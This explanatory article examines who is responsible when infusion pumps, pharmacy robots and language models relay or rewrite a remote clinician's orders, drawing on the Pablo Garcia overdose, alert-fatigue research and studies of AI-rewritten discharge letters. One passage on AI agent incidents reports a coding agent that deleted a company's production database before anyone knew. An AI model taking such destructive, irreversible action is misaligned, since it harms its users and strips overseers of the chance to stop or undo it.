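# Responsibility when AI systems pass on and adapt a remote professional's instructions

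## How a distant professional's instruction reaches a patient through a machine

Doctors, surgeons and pharmacists often treat patients from a distance. The instructing professional is the absent, licensed person who makes a judgment and sends it as an order, a prescription or a hand movement on a console. The intermediary is the person or system between that professional and the patient that carries out the instruction. Intermediaries were once nearly always people, such as nurses, clerks or other pharmacists, but now they also include dispensing robots, infusion pumps, pharmacy software, and AI models that rewrite or renew prescriptions. When the intermediary is a machine, it is harder to decide what should happen if an instruction looks wrong and who is responsible if the patient is harmed.

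In a hypothetical case, a man with bleeding in the brain lies in a small hospital. A neurologist two hundred miles away opens his chart, sees a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 168, and orders a drip of nicardipine to lower it to between 100 and 120. The order goes to a bedside pump whose software also receives readings from the cuff on the man's arm. A drug given in the ambulance has started to work, and the latest reading, taken two minutes ago, is 96, but nobody has told the neurologist.

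A mismatch is a conflict, like this one, between an instruction and what the intermediary observes or has on record about the patient. The pump could start the drip anyway. It could hold, which means delaying the order until someone with authority confirms or changes it. If the neurologist does not answer, it could escalate by sending the question to another doctor. Or it could set a lower rate itself, which would be a departure, an action that differs in substance from the instruction.

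### What can go missing at each stage

*Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, divides the path from a prescribing decision to the patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also include monitoring the patient's response. When software passes on the order, slightly finer stages are needed, because a system can receive an order correctly and still alter it. These stages are what the professional knows, what the professional puts into words or data, what the system receives, what it changes, what it or the staff do, and what comes back to the professional.

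A distant doctor's knowledge of a patient is only as current as the chart. In *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System*, Han, Sohn and colleagues (2022) measured the delay between taking a reading and recording it at a South Korean cancer hospital. The delay averaged 44.7 minutes when nurses typed in the readings by hand, and 4.3 minutes after the hospital installed monitors that sent blood pressure, pulse and temperature straight to the record. This was a before-and-after comparison of 249 patients in one hospital, so delays on other wards will differ, but 45 minutes is a long time when a patient's blood pressure is changing. Nurses still entered the breathing rate by hand, so even the new chart could show a recent blood pressure beside an older breathing rate.

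*Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) examined 25,000 US prescriptions from a single day in July 2014. Prescribers had typed the patient's directions into a 140-character free-text field, and had written "Take 1 tablet by mouth once daily" in 832 different ways. Variety alone may do little damage, but 10.1% of the directions had at least one defect that reviewers thought likely to confuse pharmacy staff or force a call to the prescriber, most often a missing dose. One prescription for metronidazole tablets told the patient to take 5 mL, which is a liquid measure. Another, for the diabetes drug metformin, broke off at "take 2 tablets in". The figures are old, and the reviewers judged likely confusion without following any patients to see what happened. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing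 on Pharmacists* also found that the most common errors needing a pharmacist's intervention began in the instructions field.

Even a clear instruction usually leaves out the reading the prescriber relied on. The order for nicardipine does not include the reading of 168, so whoever receives it cannot tell that the reading has changed.

The system may never receive a later message, such as an order to stop a drug. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 finding that pharmacies still dispensed 5% of the drugs that clinicians had discontinued. CancelRx sends an electronic cancellation over the same network as the original prescription. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* gives success rates of 92.4%, from a pilot by Pitts and colleagues, and 93%, from a study by Chui and colleagues. When a cancellation fails, the pharmacy's software still lists the drug as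 active.

Pharmacies routinely rewrite directions because technicians enter them into the pharmacy's own system in a standard form. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the harm that one wrong word can cause. Methotrexate capsules at 20 mg once weekly are an ordinary treatment, but if the pharmacy's version reads "once daily", the patient's blood cell counts can collapse and the patient can die.

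*Medication-related adverse events in health care* reports errors in about 7% of prescriptions and in 19.1% of the opportunities for error when staff give drugs. About half of the errors in giving drugs involve intravenous drugs. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Studies from 1995 counted errors by stage and attributed more of them to ordering (39–49%) than to nurses' administration (26–38%), according to AHRQ's *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*.

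If the pump holds the drip and sends no message, the neurologist will assume that the drug is running. According to *CancelRx implementation*, CancelRx deactivates the prescription and notifies the prescriber when it finds a match. In four of the cases the researchers watched, the software found no match and pharmacists had to find the prescription by hand. Pharmacists said this happened when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old.

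How often a system reports is a design choice, and it limits what the professional can still do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) examines 695 incidents, not specifically medical, involving AI agents, which are software that acts towards a user's goals. It concludes that what a person can know, stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, and that whoever deploys the system sets that amount. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the founder learned of it only when the deletion was complete. Identical software could run a pump that alerts the neurologist before starting the drip or one that sends a summary at the end of the shift.

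### Four ways to handle an instruction

A system can **carry out the instruction exactly**, as when a dispensing robot counts out thirty tablets because the order specifies thirty. Machines do this very well. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* followed more than 120 million medication orders as new technology was introduced in stages, and dispensing errors fell from 63 to 14 per million orders. But a dispensing error is a failure to supply what was ordered, so this kind of accuracy does not protect against a bad order. A hospital pharmacy robot has packed an overdose exactly as written.

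An AI system can **reword the instruction**. Amazon Pharmacy's system MEDIC, which Pais and colleagues built, uses fixed rules to standardise the prescriber's text. A small language model then picks out the dose, route and frequency, and the software assembles them into a sentence for the label. If the result conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database, or the frequency is missing, MEDIC stops and a technician writes the direction instead. MEDIC produced a direction in roughly 80% of test cases. In live use, it cut near misses, the errors that staff catch before the patient receives the drug, by 33%. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* tested a less constrained approach, in which language models write the patient's instructions themselves.

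Rewording an instruction can change its meaning without anyone noticing. Pais and colleagues give the example of "500 mg before procedure", which would be clearer as "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". The two labels give the same dose if each tablet contains 500 mg, but the reworded one halves the dose if each tablet contains 250 mg.

The machine can **apply the instruction again later**. Renewing a prescription assumes that a judgment made some months ago still holds, and Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system renews earlier prescriptions. Hospitals repeat orders at shorter intervals. *Hemodynamic Effects of Controlled‐Release Nifedipine for Tocolysis in Normotensive Pregnant Women* concerns a blood-pressure drug that doctors also use to suppress early contractions. For the first two days, staff measured the woman's blood pressure before every dose and withheld the dose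 if the systolic figure was at or below the written threshold of 90, unless the attending physician judged the drug necessary. After that, staff continued the doses but generally stopped measuring before each one, relying instead on two or three routine readings a day.

The machine can also **adjust the instruction while carrying it out**. *Effects of a Pharmacist–Physician Collaborative Protocol for Acute Blood Pressure Management* describes such a scheme for patients much like the man in the invented case. The nicardipine drip starts at 2 mg an hour. Staff raise or lower it in steps of 1 mg an hour, up to a maximum of 15 mg an hour, to keep the systolic pressure from 100 to just under 120 for the first 24 hours and from 120 to just under 140 after that. Rapid injections, which doctors were previously free to give, are not allowed. Staff ran this protocol by hand with a syringe pump, but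 software that receives the cuff's readings could apply the same steps.

Under a protocol like that, the instruction is a rule for choosing the rate, so changing the rate within the rule follows the instruction. If the neurologist had ordered the protocol, lowering the dose at a reading of 96 would follow the order, because the protocol lowers the dose when the reading is below 100. The same reduction would depart from an order for a fixed 5 mg an hour.

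*Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) sets out six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, from a robot that does nothing by itself to one that operates without supervision. These levels measure how much the human still does, but they don't cover what happens to the human's instruction. That often matters more for responsibility, because a machine with very little autonomy can repeat an outdated order every eight hours.

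### Three sources of harm

A patient can come to harm because the instruction was wrong when the professional gave it, as with the metronidazole order in millilitres. Something can also change the instruction on the way, as when weekly methotrexate became daily. An instruction that was right when given may no longer fit, as with the nicardipine order or a prescription that a pharmacy fills after the doctor has stopped the drug.

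Exact execution protects only against changes to the instruction in transit. Rewording can introduce such changes, although the checks that come with it may also catch an order that was defective from the start. Renewal carries the greatest risk of continuing an instruction that is out of date. Adjustment addresses that problem but depends on the sensor. If a faulty monitor showed a blood pressure of 96 when the true value was 150, a pump that followed its instructions exactly would withhold a drug the patient needs.

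The sources can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the man's blood pressure had fallen to 96 when the neurologist signed the order, but the chart still showed 168 because a nurse had not yet typed in the new figure. The order was wrong for the patient from the start, yet the neurologist may have done what any good neurologist would do with that chart. A court would want the time of each reading, the order as sent and the order as received. It would also decide separately whether the instruction was wrong and whether the neurologist was careless.

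### The legal terms

A patient who sues over an injury of this kind usually brings a claim in tort, the body of law that deals with compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States it is mainly state law. The commonest claim is negligence, and Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what the injured person must ordinarily prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the patient some care. Doctors owe it to their patients; what a software company owes to a patient it has never dealt with is less obvious.
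- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the connection was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen harm of this sort.
- **Damage.** The patient suffered an injury that the law recognises. If a nurse stops the drip before the pressure falls any further, there may have been an error and a breach, but there is probably no claim.

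A clinician breaches a duty by falling short of the **standard of care**, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) defines as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Germany and the United States both require a duty, a breach and a causal link, but they establish the standard differently. American juries commonly choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely on court-appointed experts.

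**Vicarious liability** makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the bedside nurse carelessly overrides the pump's alarm, the patient can sue the hospital as well as the nurse. Software is not an employee, so a claim against the hospital over the pump itself needs another legal basis, such as the hospital's own carelessness in choosing or maintaining it.

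**Product liability** applies to commercial sellers of defective products. The patient must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but in many claims need not show that the seller was careless. An inadequate warning can also be the basis for a claim. Under the US learned intermediary doctrine, however, the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber instead of the patient.

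**Comparative fault** divides responsibility for one injury by percentage. It matters here because, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out, failures by the developer, the hospital and the surgeon can combine to cause a single injury. Suppose a jury sets the man's damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the pump's maker and 20% to the neurologist. In the simplest version, they pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. Edelman (2007) notes that the method dominates American tort cases even though its most basic step, apportioning the fault, remains uncertain. The patient's own share of the fault also counts, and in some states it can end the claim. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, explains in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) that under a strict threshold, a claimant who is 50.1% at fault gets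 nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a substantial sum.

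## Pharmacy robots that fill an order exactly as written

A hospital dispensing robot packs the order it receives, right or wrong, so the people and software around it have to catch any mistake.

### From the doctor's order to the bedside

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center, a doctor enters the order in the electronic record. Software compares the dose with its limits for that drug and shows a warning if the dose falls outside them. The order then waits for a pharmacist. According to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor* by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter, no order at the hospital goes straight from the doctor's electronic signature to the nurse.

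Wachter describes in O'Reilly's *The Robot* how some approved orders go to a technician, who reads a printed label and pours the pills from a bottle or tears them from a strip. Others go to the robot, which takes the drug from a stocked shelf and seals it in a bar-coded packet. According to UCSF's announcement of the system, the machine gathers 12 hours of a patient's doses on a thin plastic ring. A van carries the rings to locked cabinets on the wards.

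At the bedside, the nurse scans the packet and the patient's wristband. Software compares both with the medication administration record, the electronic list of what each patient should receive and when. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues explain in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008) that the scan should help confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. They also list ways staff get around the scanner, so even this check depends on how people use it.

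| Check | What it compares | Can it catch a wrong order? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose warning | The ordered dose with limits held in the software | Yes, unless someone dismisses it |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with the patient's record and the pharmacist's own knowledge | Yes |
| Robot's picking | The drug and quantity with the approved order | No |
| Bedside scan | The packet and the patient with the administration record | No |
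| Nurse's judgment | The dose in hand with what the nurse knows of the drug and the patient | Yes |

The robot and the scanner check only whether the hospital is following the approved order, on the assumption that the order is correct. This protects patients when the order is right and someone later misreads it. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a woman whose doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of the seizure drug phenytoin, which the nurse misread as 8,000 mg. The misread dose took 32 vials instead of four. The patient died within minutes of the infusion. A machine that compared the quantity with the order could have caught the error.

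### The overdose of Pablo Garcia

In July 2013, UCSF's children's hospital admitted 16-year-old Pablo Garcia for a colonoscopy. He had a rare immune disease, and O'Reilly's *The Patient*, another chapter of Wachter's book, gives his weight as about 85 pounds. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Doctors measure Septra doses by trimethoprim, one of its two ingredients, and a double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of it.

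The resident, a doctor still in training, first ordered the drug by body weight, in milligrams per kilogram. The pharmacist told her to change the order to a dose of 160 mg. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the hospital had set up the ordering screen to keep whichever unit the doctor had last used. So when the resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, the screen recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram.

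Garcia weighed about 38.5 kg, so the software worked out the dose like this:

- 160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg
- 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The number of tablets matched his weight in kilograms because the two 160s cancel out. UCSF's dosing guide for adults gives 15 mg per kg a day for pneumocystis pneumonia, a serious lung infection. The order called for more than ten times that amount in a single dose.

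The pharmacist's query was a reasonable safety check, but it also made the resident enter the order a second time, which gave her a new chance to get it wrong. When a professional is asked to confirm or correct an instruction, somebody therefore has to examine any corrected version as carefully as the original.

The software warned the resident that the dose was far too high. She overrode the warning, probably because most of the alerts she had seen before were unnecessary, according to ALiEM, a medical education site. The pharmacist also dismissed a warning. He was working with three other pharmacists in a room that Wachter compares to a camper van, and alerts came up on nearly every other drug. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit beside it.

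The order then went to the robot, which collected 38½ tablets and put them on half a dozen rings. A pharmacist told Wachter, in an interview quoted on the blog Rough Type, that the hospital had "eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot" because the machine was so accurate. Other hospitals have kept such checks. Penn Medicine's *A Prescription for Pharmacy Innovation* describes pharmacists checking and rechecking the medication as a robot packs it.

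In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter argues that a technician pouring Septra from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. That seems likely with Garcia's 38 tablets, which filled half a cup, but people are less dependable when the error is smaller. A tenfold error may change only the strength of one tablet or the number on a label. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner describes a doctor who meant to prescribe 2 mg of a bladder drug for a child and wrote 20 mg. The pharmacist noticed that the dose seemed high but didn't question it then. In the US case *Lovecchio v Rosenthal*, a pharmacist did not notice that a heart drug was at three times the typical dose, and *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* reports that the pharmacist had to pay $250,000 of the $1 million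 verdict.

The nurse had been at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor that evening. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office*, she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the scanner showed that the order required 38 more. She wanted to know whether the dose was safe, but the scanner could only confirm that it matched the order.

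She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he didn't object either and swallowed them all.

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that he later became anxious and mildly confused, with tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over". Hours after taking the pills, he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

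KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists the causes the hospital's investigation found, including an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, alert fatigue, a nurse on an unfamiliar floor, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. UCSF dismissed none of the staff involved and changed the record system and its procedures.

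Wachter calls part of what happened automation bias, which O'Reilly's *The Nurse* defines as trusting software so much that people ignore other information, including what they see and hear. The nurse had some reason for her trust, since two qualified people had approved the order. But both had overlooked the same unit, so the second approval added much less assurance than it appeared to.

### What the robot's accuracy measures

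Lynn Paulsen, UCSF's director of pharmaceutical services, told the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress that a robot makes fewer than one error per million doses picked. She put the error rate of most good manual systems at 0.5% to 1.5%, or 5,000 to 15,000 per million, before a second check. UCSF reported that the robot had prepared 350,000 doses during its introduction without an error.

A run of 350,000 doses without an error cannot by itself establish an error rate below one per million. A machine that averaged nine errors per million would still have about a 4% chance of such a run. But the run does make an error rate anywhere near the manual figures very unlikely.

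Independent evaluations also find large improvements, though smaller than Paulsen's comparison suggests. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* found that the dispensing errors a pharmacy caught fell from 0.204% of prescribed medicines to 0.044% after it introduced robots. Staff caught 83 wrong strengths among about 159,000 medicines before the change and none among about 114,000 in the last period. Errors in quantity fell by roughly three-quarters. The overall error rate remained far above one per million, probably because the study covered more of the dispensing process than the robots' picking.

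In *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*, robots and automated cabinets on a hospital ward for older patients more than halved the discrepancies between what doctors ordered and what nurses gave. These researchers, too, treated the order as correct. By that standard, the hospital treated Garcia correctly, because the robot packed the drug, strength and quantity ordered, and the nurse gave all of it to the right patient.

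Suppose a hospital fills a million orders and 7% of them contain an error, the rate that *Medication-related adverse events in health care* gives for prescriptions. A robot as accurate as Paulsen describes would add at most about one error. It would also fill all 70,000 faulty orders as written, unless someone had corrected them first. Technicians working by hand would add thousands of errors, many of which a second check would catch. But they could also question some of the 70,000 faulty orders.

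The hospital could keep the robot and restore that chance by sending orders for unusual quantities to a person. A rule that flagged any single dose of more than, say, ten tablets would have interrupted Garcia's order without slowing the great majority of others. The person who receives a flagged order must then decide whether to hold or fill it.

### Warnings that doctors can dismiss, and hard stops

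A dose limit can trigger a warning or a hard stop. A doctor can dismiss a warning and continue, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor changes it or, in some designs, a second person authorises it. The software at UCSF only warned the resident and the pharmacist, so both could continue.

WBUR's *Docs Routinely Ignore E-Prescription Warnings* (2009) reported on research at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in which doctors ignored more than 75% of electronic alerts about possible medication errors. They trusted their own judgment more than the software. Saul Weingart, who was in charge of patient safety at the institute, also said that doctors stop paying attention because they get so many alerts. The figure is old, but Wachter described the same problem years later in WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*. He said that physicians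 get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, apparently the total for all the doctors in a hospital.

Wachter told PSNet that someone may ignore an important alert because there were 57 others that day. If all 57 were unnecessary, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time. It would be hard to persuade that doctor to read each one carefully, and adding more warnings would make it harder.

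Many alerts deserve to be dismissed, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are making bad decisions. The outcomes of the overrides are more informative. PSNet summarises a study of all the antibiotic prescriptions for which prescribers had overridden an alert. These prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases an overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. The investigators used the results to remove some useless alerts. A hospital could use the same records to decide which warnings should become hard stops.

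Pharmacists also override warnings. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who transferred to a rehabilitation hospital with paperwork listing ten times her correct dose of digoxin, a heart drug. Her home medication list had said 0.0625 without a unit. The new hospital's software didn't accept milligrams, so the admitting resident correctly converted the listed dose to micrograms, but the error carried over and the order was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The software warned the pharmacist that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required a call to the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and the nurse gave the drug.

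A hard stop with a sensible limit would have prevented both overdoses. For someone of Garcia's weight, 15 mg per kg a day is 578 mg, or about three and a half tablets. A hard stop at three times that amount would allow almost 11 tablets a day. Doctors could still order unusually high doses, but the software would block an order for 38½ tablets.

Generous dose limits miss smaller errors, such as a doubled dose. Tighter limits catch more of them but also block legitimate treatment, and in an emergency the delay can cause harm. It makes sense to reserve hard stops for doses that are almost never right and to give doctors a quick way to reach a second person who can authorise an exception.

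The stop also depends on accurate data. *A Case-Study of Metoclopramide Prescription Error* describes a French intensive care unit that normally used 10 mg ampoules of the anti-nausea drug. France had withdrawn a 100 mg ampoule in 2014, but the unit's ordering software still accepted prescriptions for it because nobody had updated the drug library. Weight-based limits can also fail if staff enter the wrong weight. In *A Weighty Mistake*, Bokser (2013) discusses how computerised ordering can make staff complacent about weight-based doses for children. If a nurse had entered Garcia's 85 pounds as 85 kilograms, every limit based on his weight would have more than doubled.

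### When the pharmacist is somewhere else

In telepharmacy, a technician prepares the drug in a clinic or small pharmacy while a pharmacist elsewhere reviews the order, often using photographs of the label and tablets. A dispensing kiosk replaces the technician with a locked machine that releases the packet once a pharmacist approves it. Internet pharmacies mail the drug to the patient. According to a post on the BMJ's website, use of England's electronic prescription service grew sharply after March 2020, and internet pharmacies gained many patients.

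A photograph lets the pharmacist compare the tablets with the order but, like a bar code, cannot show that the order itself is right. To judge that, the pharmacist needs the patient's history and enough time to read it. Working remotely can also remove an informal check, because a patient at a counter may mention that the usual dose is one tablet. The service can restore that conversation by requiring a video call before it releases the drug.

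Software can do part of the review. Near misses at Amazon Pharmacy fell after it introduced MEDIC, which is evidence that such checks help with directions. It is weaker evidence that they catch wrong orders, because a direction can be clear, complete and consistent with the pharmacy's drug database and still be wrong for a particular patient.

Software could also compare a new order with the patient's previous dose. Garcia's regular dose was one tablet, and software can detect a 38-fold increase without any knowledge of pharmacology. A small increase shouldn't trigger an alarm, because doses do change for good reasons. The old dose can also be wrong or incomplete, as it was on the list of the woman who took digoxin. A system would therefore do better to check the order against the drug's usual range as well, and to send it to a pharmacist if either comparison shows a large difference.

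In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor* (2026), Wachter says people are bad at staying alert when technology has been right the last hundred times. He mentions that airport security managers insert pictures of weapons to keep screeners attentive, and wonders whether hospitals could similarly plant false errors, as long as none reached a patient. In the long run, he expects a second AI to do the checking more often.

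A second AI would add less if it made the same mistakes as the first. Two checkers that each miss one wrong order in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same orders. A second model given only the final order would have received 160 mg per kg for Garcia, with no sign that the pharmacist had asked for 160 mg. A model also given the pharmacist's message and the list of drugs Garcia took at home would have had two more reasons to stop the order.

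## Software that rewrites a clinician's instructions for patients

Unlike a dispensing robot, which doesn't change the wording of an order, software that prepares a discharge letter for the patient has to reword the letter. Hospital doctors write these letters mainly for the patient's family doctor, and many patients can't follow them. The patient may read only the rewritten version closely, so an error in it can change what they do at home even if the original letter was right.

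### How a model rewrites a letter

A large language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from its training data. To rewrite a letter, a hospital gives the model the letter and a prompt, which contains directions on things like length and reading level. The model then writes a new text instead of just replacing the hard words in the doctor's sentences, so nothing guarantees that it will keep a dose or a warning. It can also add a detail that is typical of such letters but missing from the original.

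Much of the work goes into writing the prompt. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York spent six weeks trying hundreds of versions. They wanted one page of questions and answers at a sixth-grade reading level (age 11 or 12). The prompt they chose included sample letters and rewrites for the model to imitate.

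In *What's Going On With Me* (2025), Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues at the University of Tübingen in Germany divided the job into stages. The model first extracted the basic facts, then wrote a general summary, and finally listed what the patient should do and why.

A hospital can also fix the headings of the patient's version in advance. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, used software that blocks any output in the wrong format. The source documents came from meetings where cancer specialists recommend treatment based on a tumour's genetics. The software guarantees that all the required sections are present, but the model can still put the wrong treatment in one of them.

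### How the meaning can change

Suppose a doctor sends a woman with heart failure home with these four lines:

1. Furosemide 40 mg, one tablet each morning.
2. Second tablet at 2 pm only if weight rises by more than 2 kg in three days.
3. Stop ibuprofen.
4. CT: small lung nodule, probably benign. Repeat in three months.

Furosemide makes the body shed the fluid that builds up when the heart pumps too weakly. A rewrite could go wrong in several ways:

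| Change | Rewritten text | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dose | "Take two furosemide tablets each morning." | She takes double the dose and becomes dehydrated |
| Lost condition | "Take another tablet at 2 pm." | She takes the extra tablet every day |
| Omission | No mention of ibuprofen | She keeps taking a painkiller that makes the body retain fluid |
| Tentative opinion made firm | "The scan found a harmless spot on your lung." | She sees no reason to have the second scan |
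| Invention | "Drink plenty of water." | She drinks more than her heart can cope with |

The timing matters too. If the rewrite moved the second tablet from 2 pm to bedtime, she would keep getting up at night to go to the toilet.

These sentences all read well, and the advice about water would suit many other patients. The missing condition may be the hardest error to notice, because the drug, dose and time all match the letter.

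Researchers have found real changes of most of these kinds. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI* (2024), Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues report that a model changed the instructions for the epilepsy drug carbamazepine from one 400 mg tablet twice a day to two, which raised the daily dose from 800 mg to 1,600 mg. One of the NYU rewrites gave chest pain as the reason for a patient's admission, although chest pain did not appear in the hospital's account of the stay. In a Tübingen letter, an ultrasound that showed no sign of a mass in the pancreas became a statement that the pancreas had no issues, although the scan had ruled out much less than that.

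Vague wording can do similar damage. Eisinger and colleagues gave only partial credit to a rewrite that told the patient to avoid "anti-inflammatory pain medications" without naming ibuprofen. The woman with heart failure might try to follow that advice and still take ibuprofen, because she doesn't know it is one of those medications.

Some additions are useful. An added sentence explaining what furosemide does may help the patient see why the tablet matters. Pakull and colleagues therefore did not count an explanation as an error just because it was missing from the source. They checked statements about the patient against the source document and general explanations against established medical knowledge.

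### Error rates in older models

The best-known figures come from models several generations old. Zaretsky and colleagues used GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 to rewrite 50 discharge summaries, chosen at random from those NYU's hospitals produced in June. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level fell from eleventh grade to sixth. Two junior doctors each compared every rewrite with its original, for a total of 100 reviews.

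Of those reviews, 54 gave the top rating for accuracy and 18 raised a possible safety concern. Each summary had two reviewers, so the 18 concerns could involve between 9 and 18 summaries. The two doctors agreed on whether a summary deserved the top rating only 48% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 involved omissions and only four involved invented information. The researchers attribute the omissions partly to their own prompt, since short texts score well for readability but have less room for detail. A model told to cut a letter by more than three-quarters must leave things out, and the prompt only roughly specifies which ones.

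Stanceski and colleagues had the older GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. Reviewers with medical or pharmacy training found that the model caused potentially harmful problems in 18 of the rewrites and less serious ones in 28. With a sample of that size, the true rate of potentially harmful problems could plausibly be from about 12% to 27%.

The model handled drugs better than follow-up actions, such as appointments and tests. It included every drug in 90% of cases and added a new one in 3%, but it included every follow-up action in only half of cases and added new ones in 42%. The reading level fell only from grade 10.7 to 10.1, so these patients would have risked errors for slightly simpler instructions.

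The Tübingen team wrote three discharge letters about invented patients and had GPT-4 rewrite each one five times. Doctors found medical errors in 31 of the 787 sentences, or 3.9%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 18% figure because it counts sentences instead of whole documents, and the 15 letters averaged about two wrong sentences each. Some of the errors were minor, such as one letter giving the upper limit of normal for a blood sugar test as 6% instead of 5.7%.

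GPT-4 added the information in 204 of the 787 sentences. About 11% of those sentences (22) were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the rest (9).

The original letters also contained 72 points that the doctors considered important for safety. Most of the rewrites fully covered 56 of them but left out 11 altogether, nine of which were about the reason for an instruction. The woman with heart failure might learn that she should stop ibuprofen but not that it makes her body hold on to fluid, so she would have no reason to avoid a similar painkiller.

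### Newer models

*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that newer models have reduced the risk of harmful inaccuracies. GPT-5 is the newest model with detailed results here, though it is no longer the latest. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (2026), three orthopaedic surgeons compared 100 GPT-5 rewrites with the original scan reports. The median score was 5 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and not being misleading. These results are encouraging, but a shoulder scan report has no doses that a rewrite could double and few conditions that it could leave out. By contrast, the median discharge summary in the GPT-3.5 study listed nine drugs.

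Results on harder documents are less reassuring. Pakull and colleagues asked seven cancer specialists to check 50 rewrites by Llama 3.3, the best of eight models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The specialists called an error critical if it could harm a patient. They found critical errors in 5 of the 25 rewrites made when the prompt contained only directions, and in 10 of the 25 made when it also included an expert's text as an example. The difference could be due to chance. But adding the example improved most of the automatic scores, which mainly measure how closely a rewrite resembles an expert's version. A hospital that relied on those scores would therefore have chosen the prompt with more critical errors.

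Omissions also persist in AI-written summaries for clinicians. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that looks for missing information. Two doctors reviewed its findings on 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays and agreed on at least one real omission in 24 of them. These omissions did not necessarily endanger patients, since any summary has to leave something out. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that doctors at Stanford, where the tool is in daily use, found some omissions and inaccuracies but few invented details.

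### Comparison with doctors' own writing

Doctors also make mistakes in these documents. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a UCSF study, compared doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays with summaries of the same stays written by a model. The 22 senior doctors who reviewed them did not know which was which. They rated the overall quality about the same, at 3.77 out of 5 for the doctors' summaries and 3.67 for the model's, and had no clear preference.

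The model's accounts were shorter and more coherent than the doctors' but less complete. They averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the doctors' accounts. A typical error was equally harmful in both, but the model's accounts scored higher for overall potential harm, at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the doctors'. Both scores are low. Only one account, written by the model, scored 4 or more, the level at which reviewers thought permanent harm was possible.

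These accounts were written for other clinicians, so the study does not measure how well a model explains things to patients. It does show that the source document is unreliable too. Even if a model added no errors of its own, its rewrite of an average doctor's account would pass on nearly two errors if it accepted everything in the account as true.

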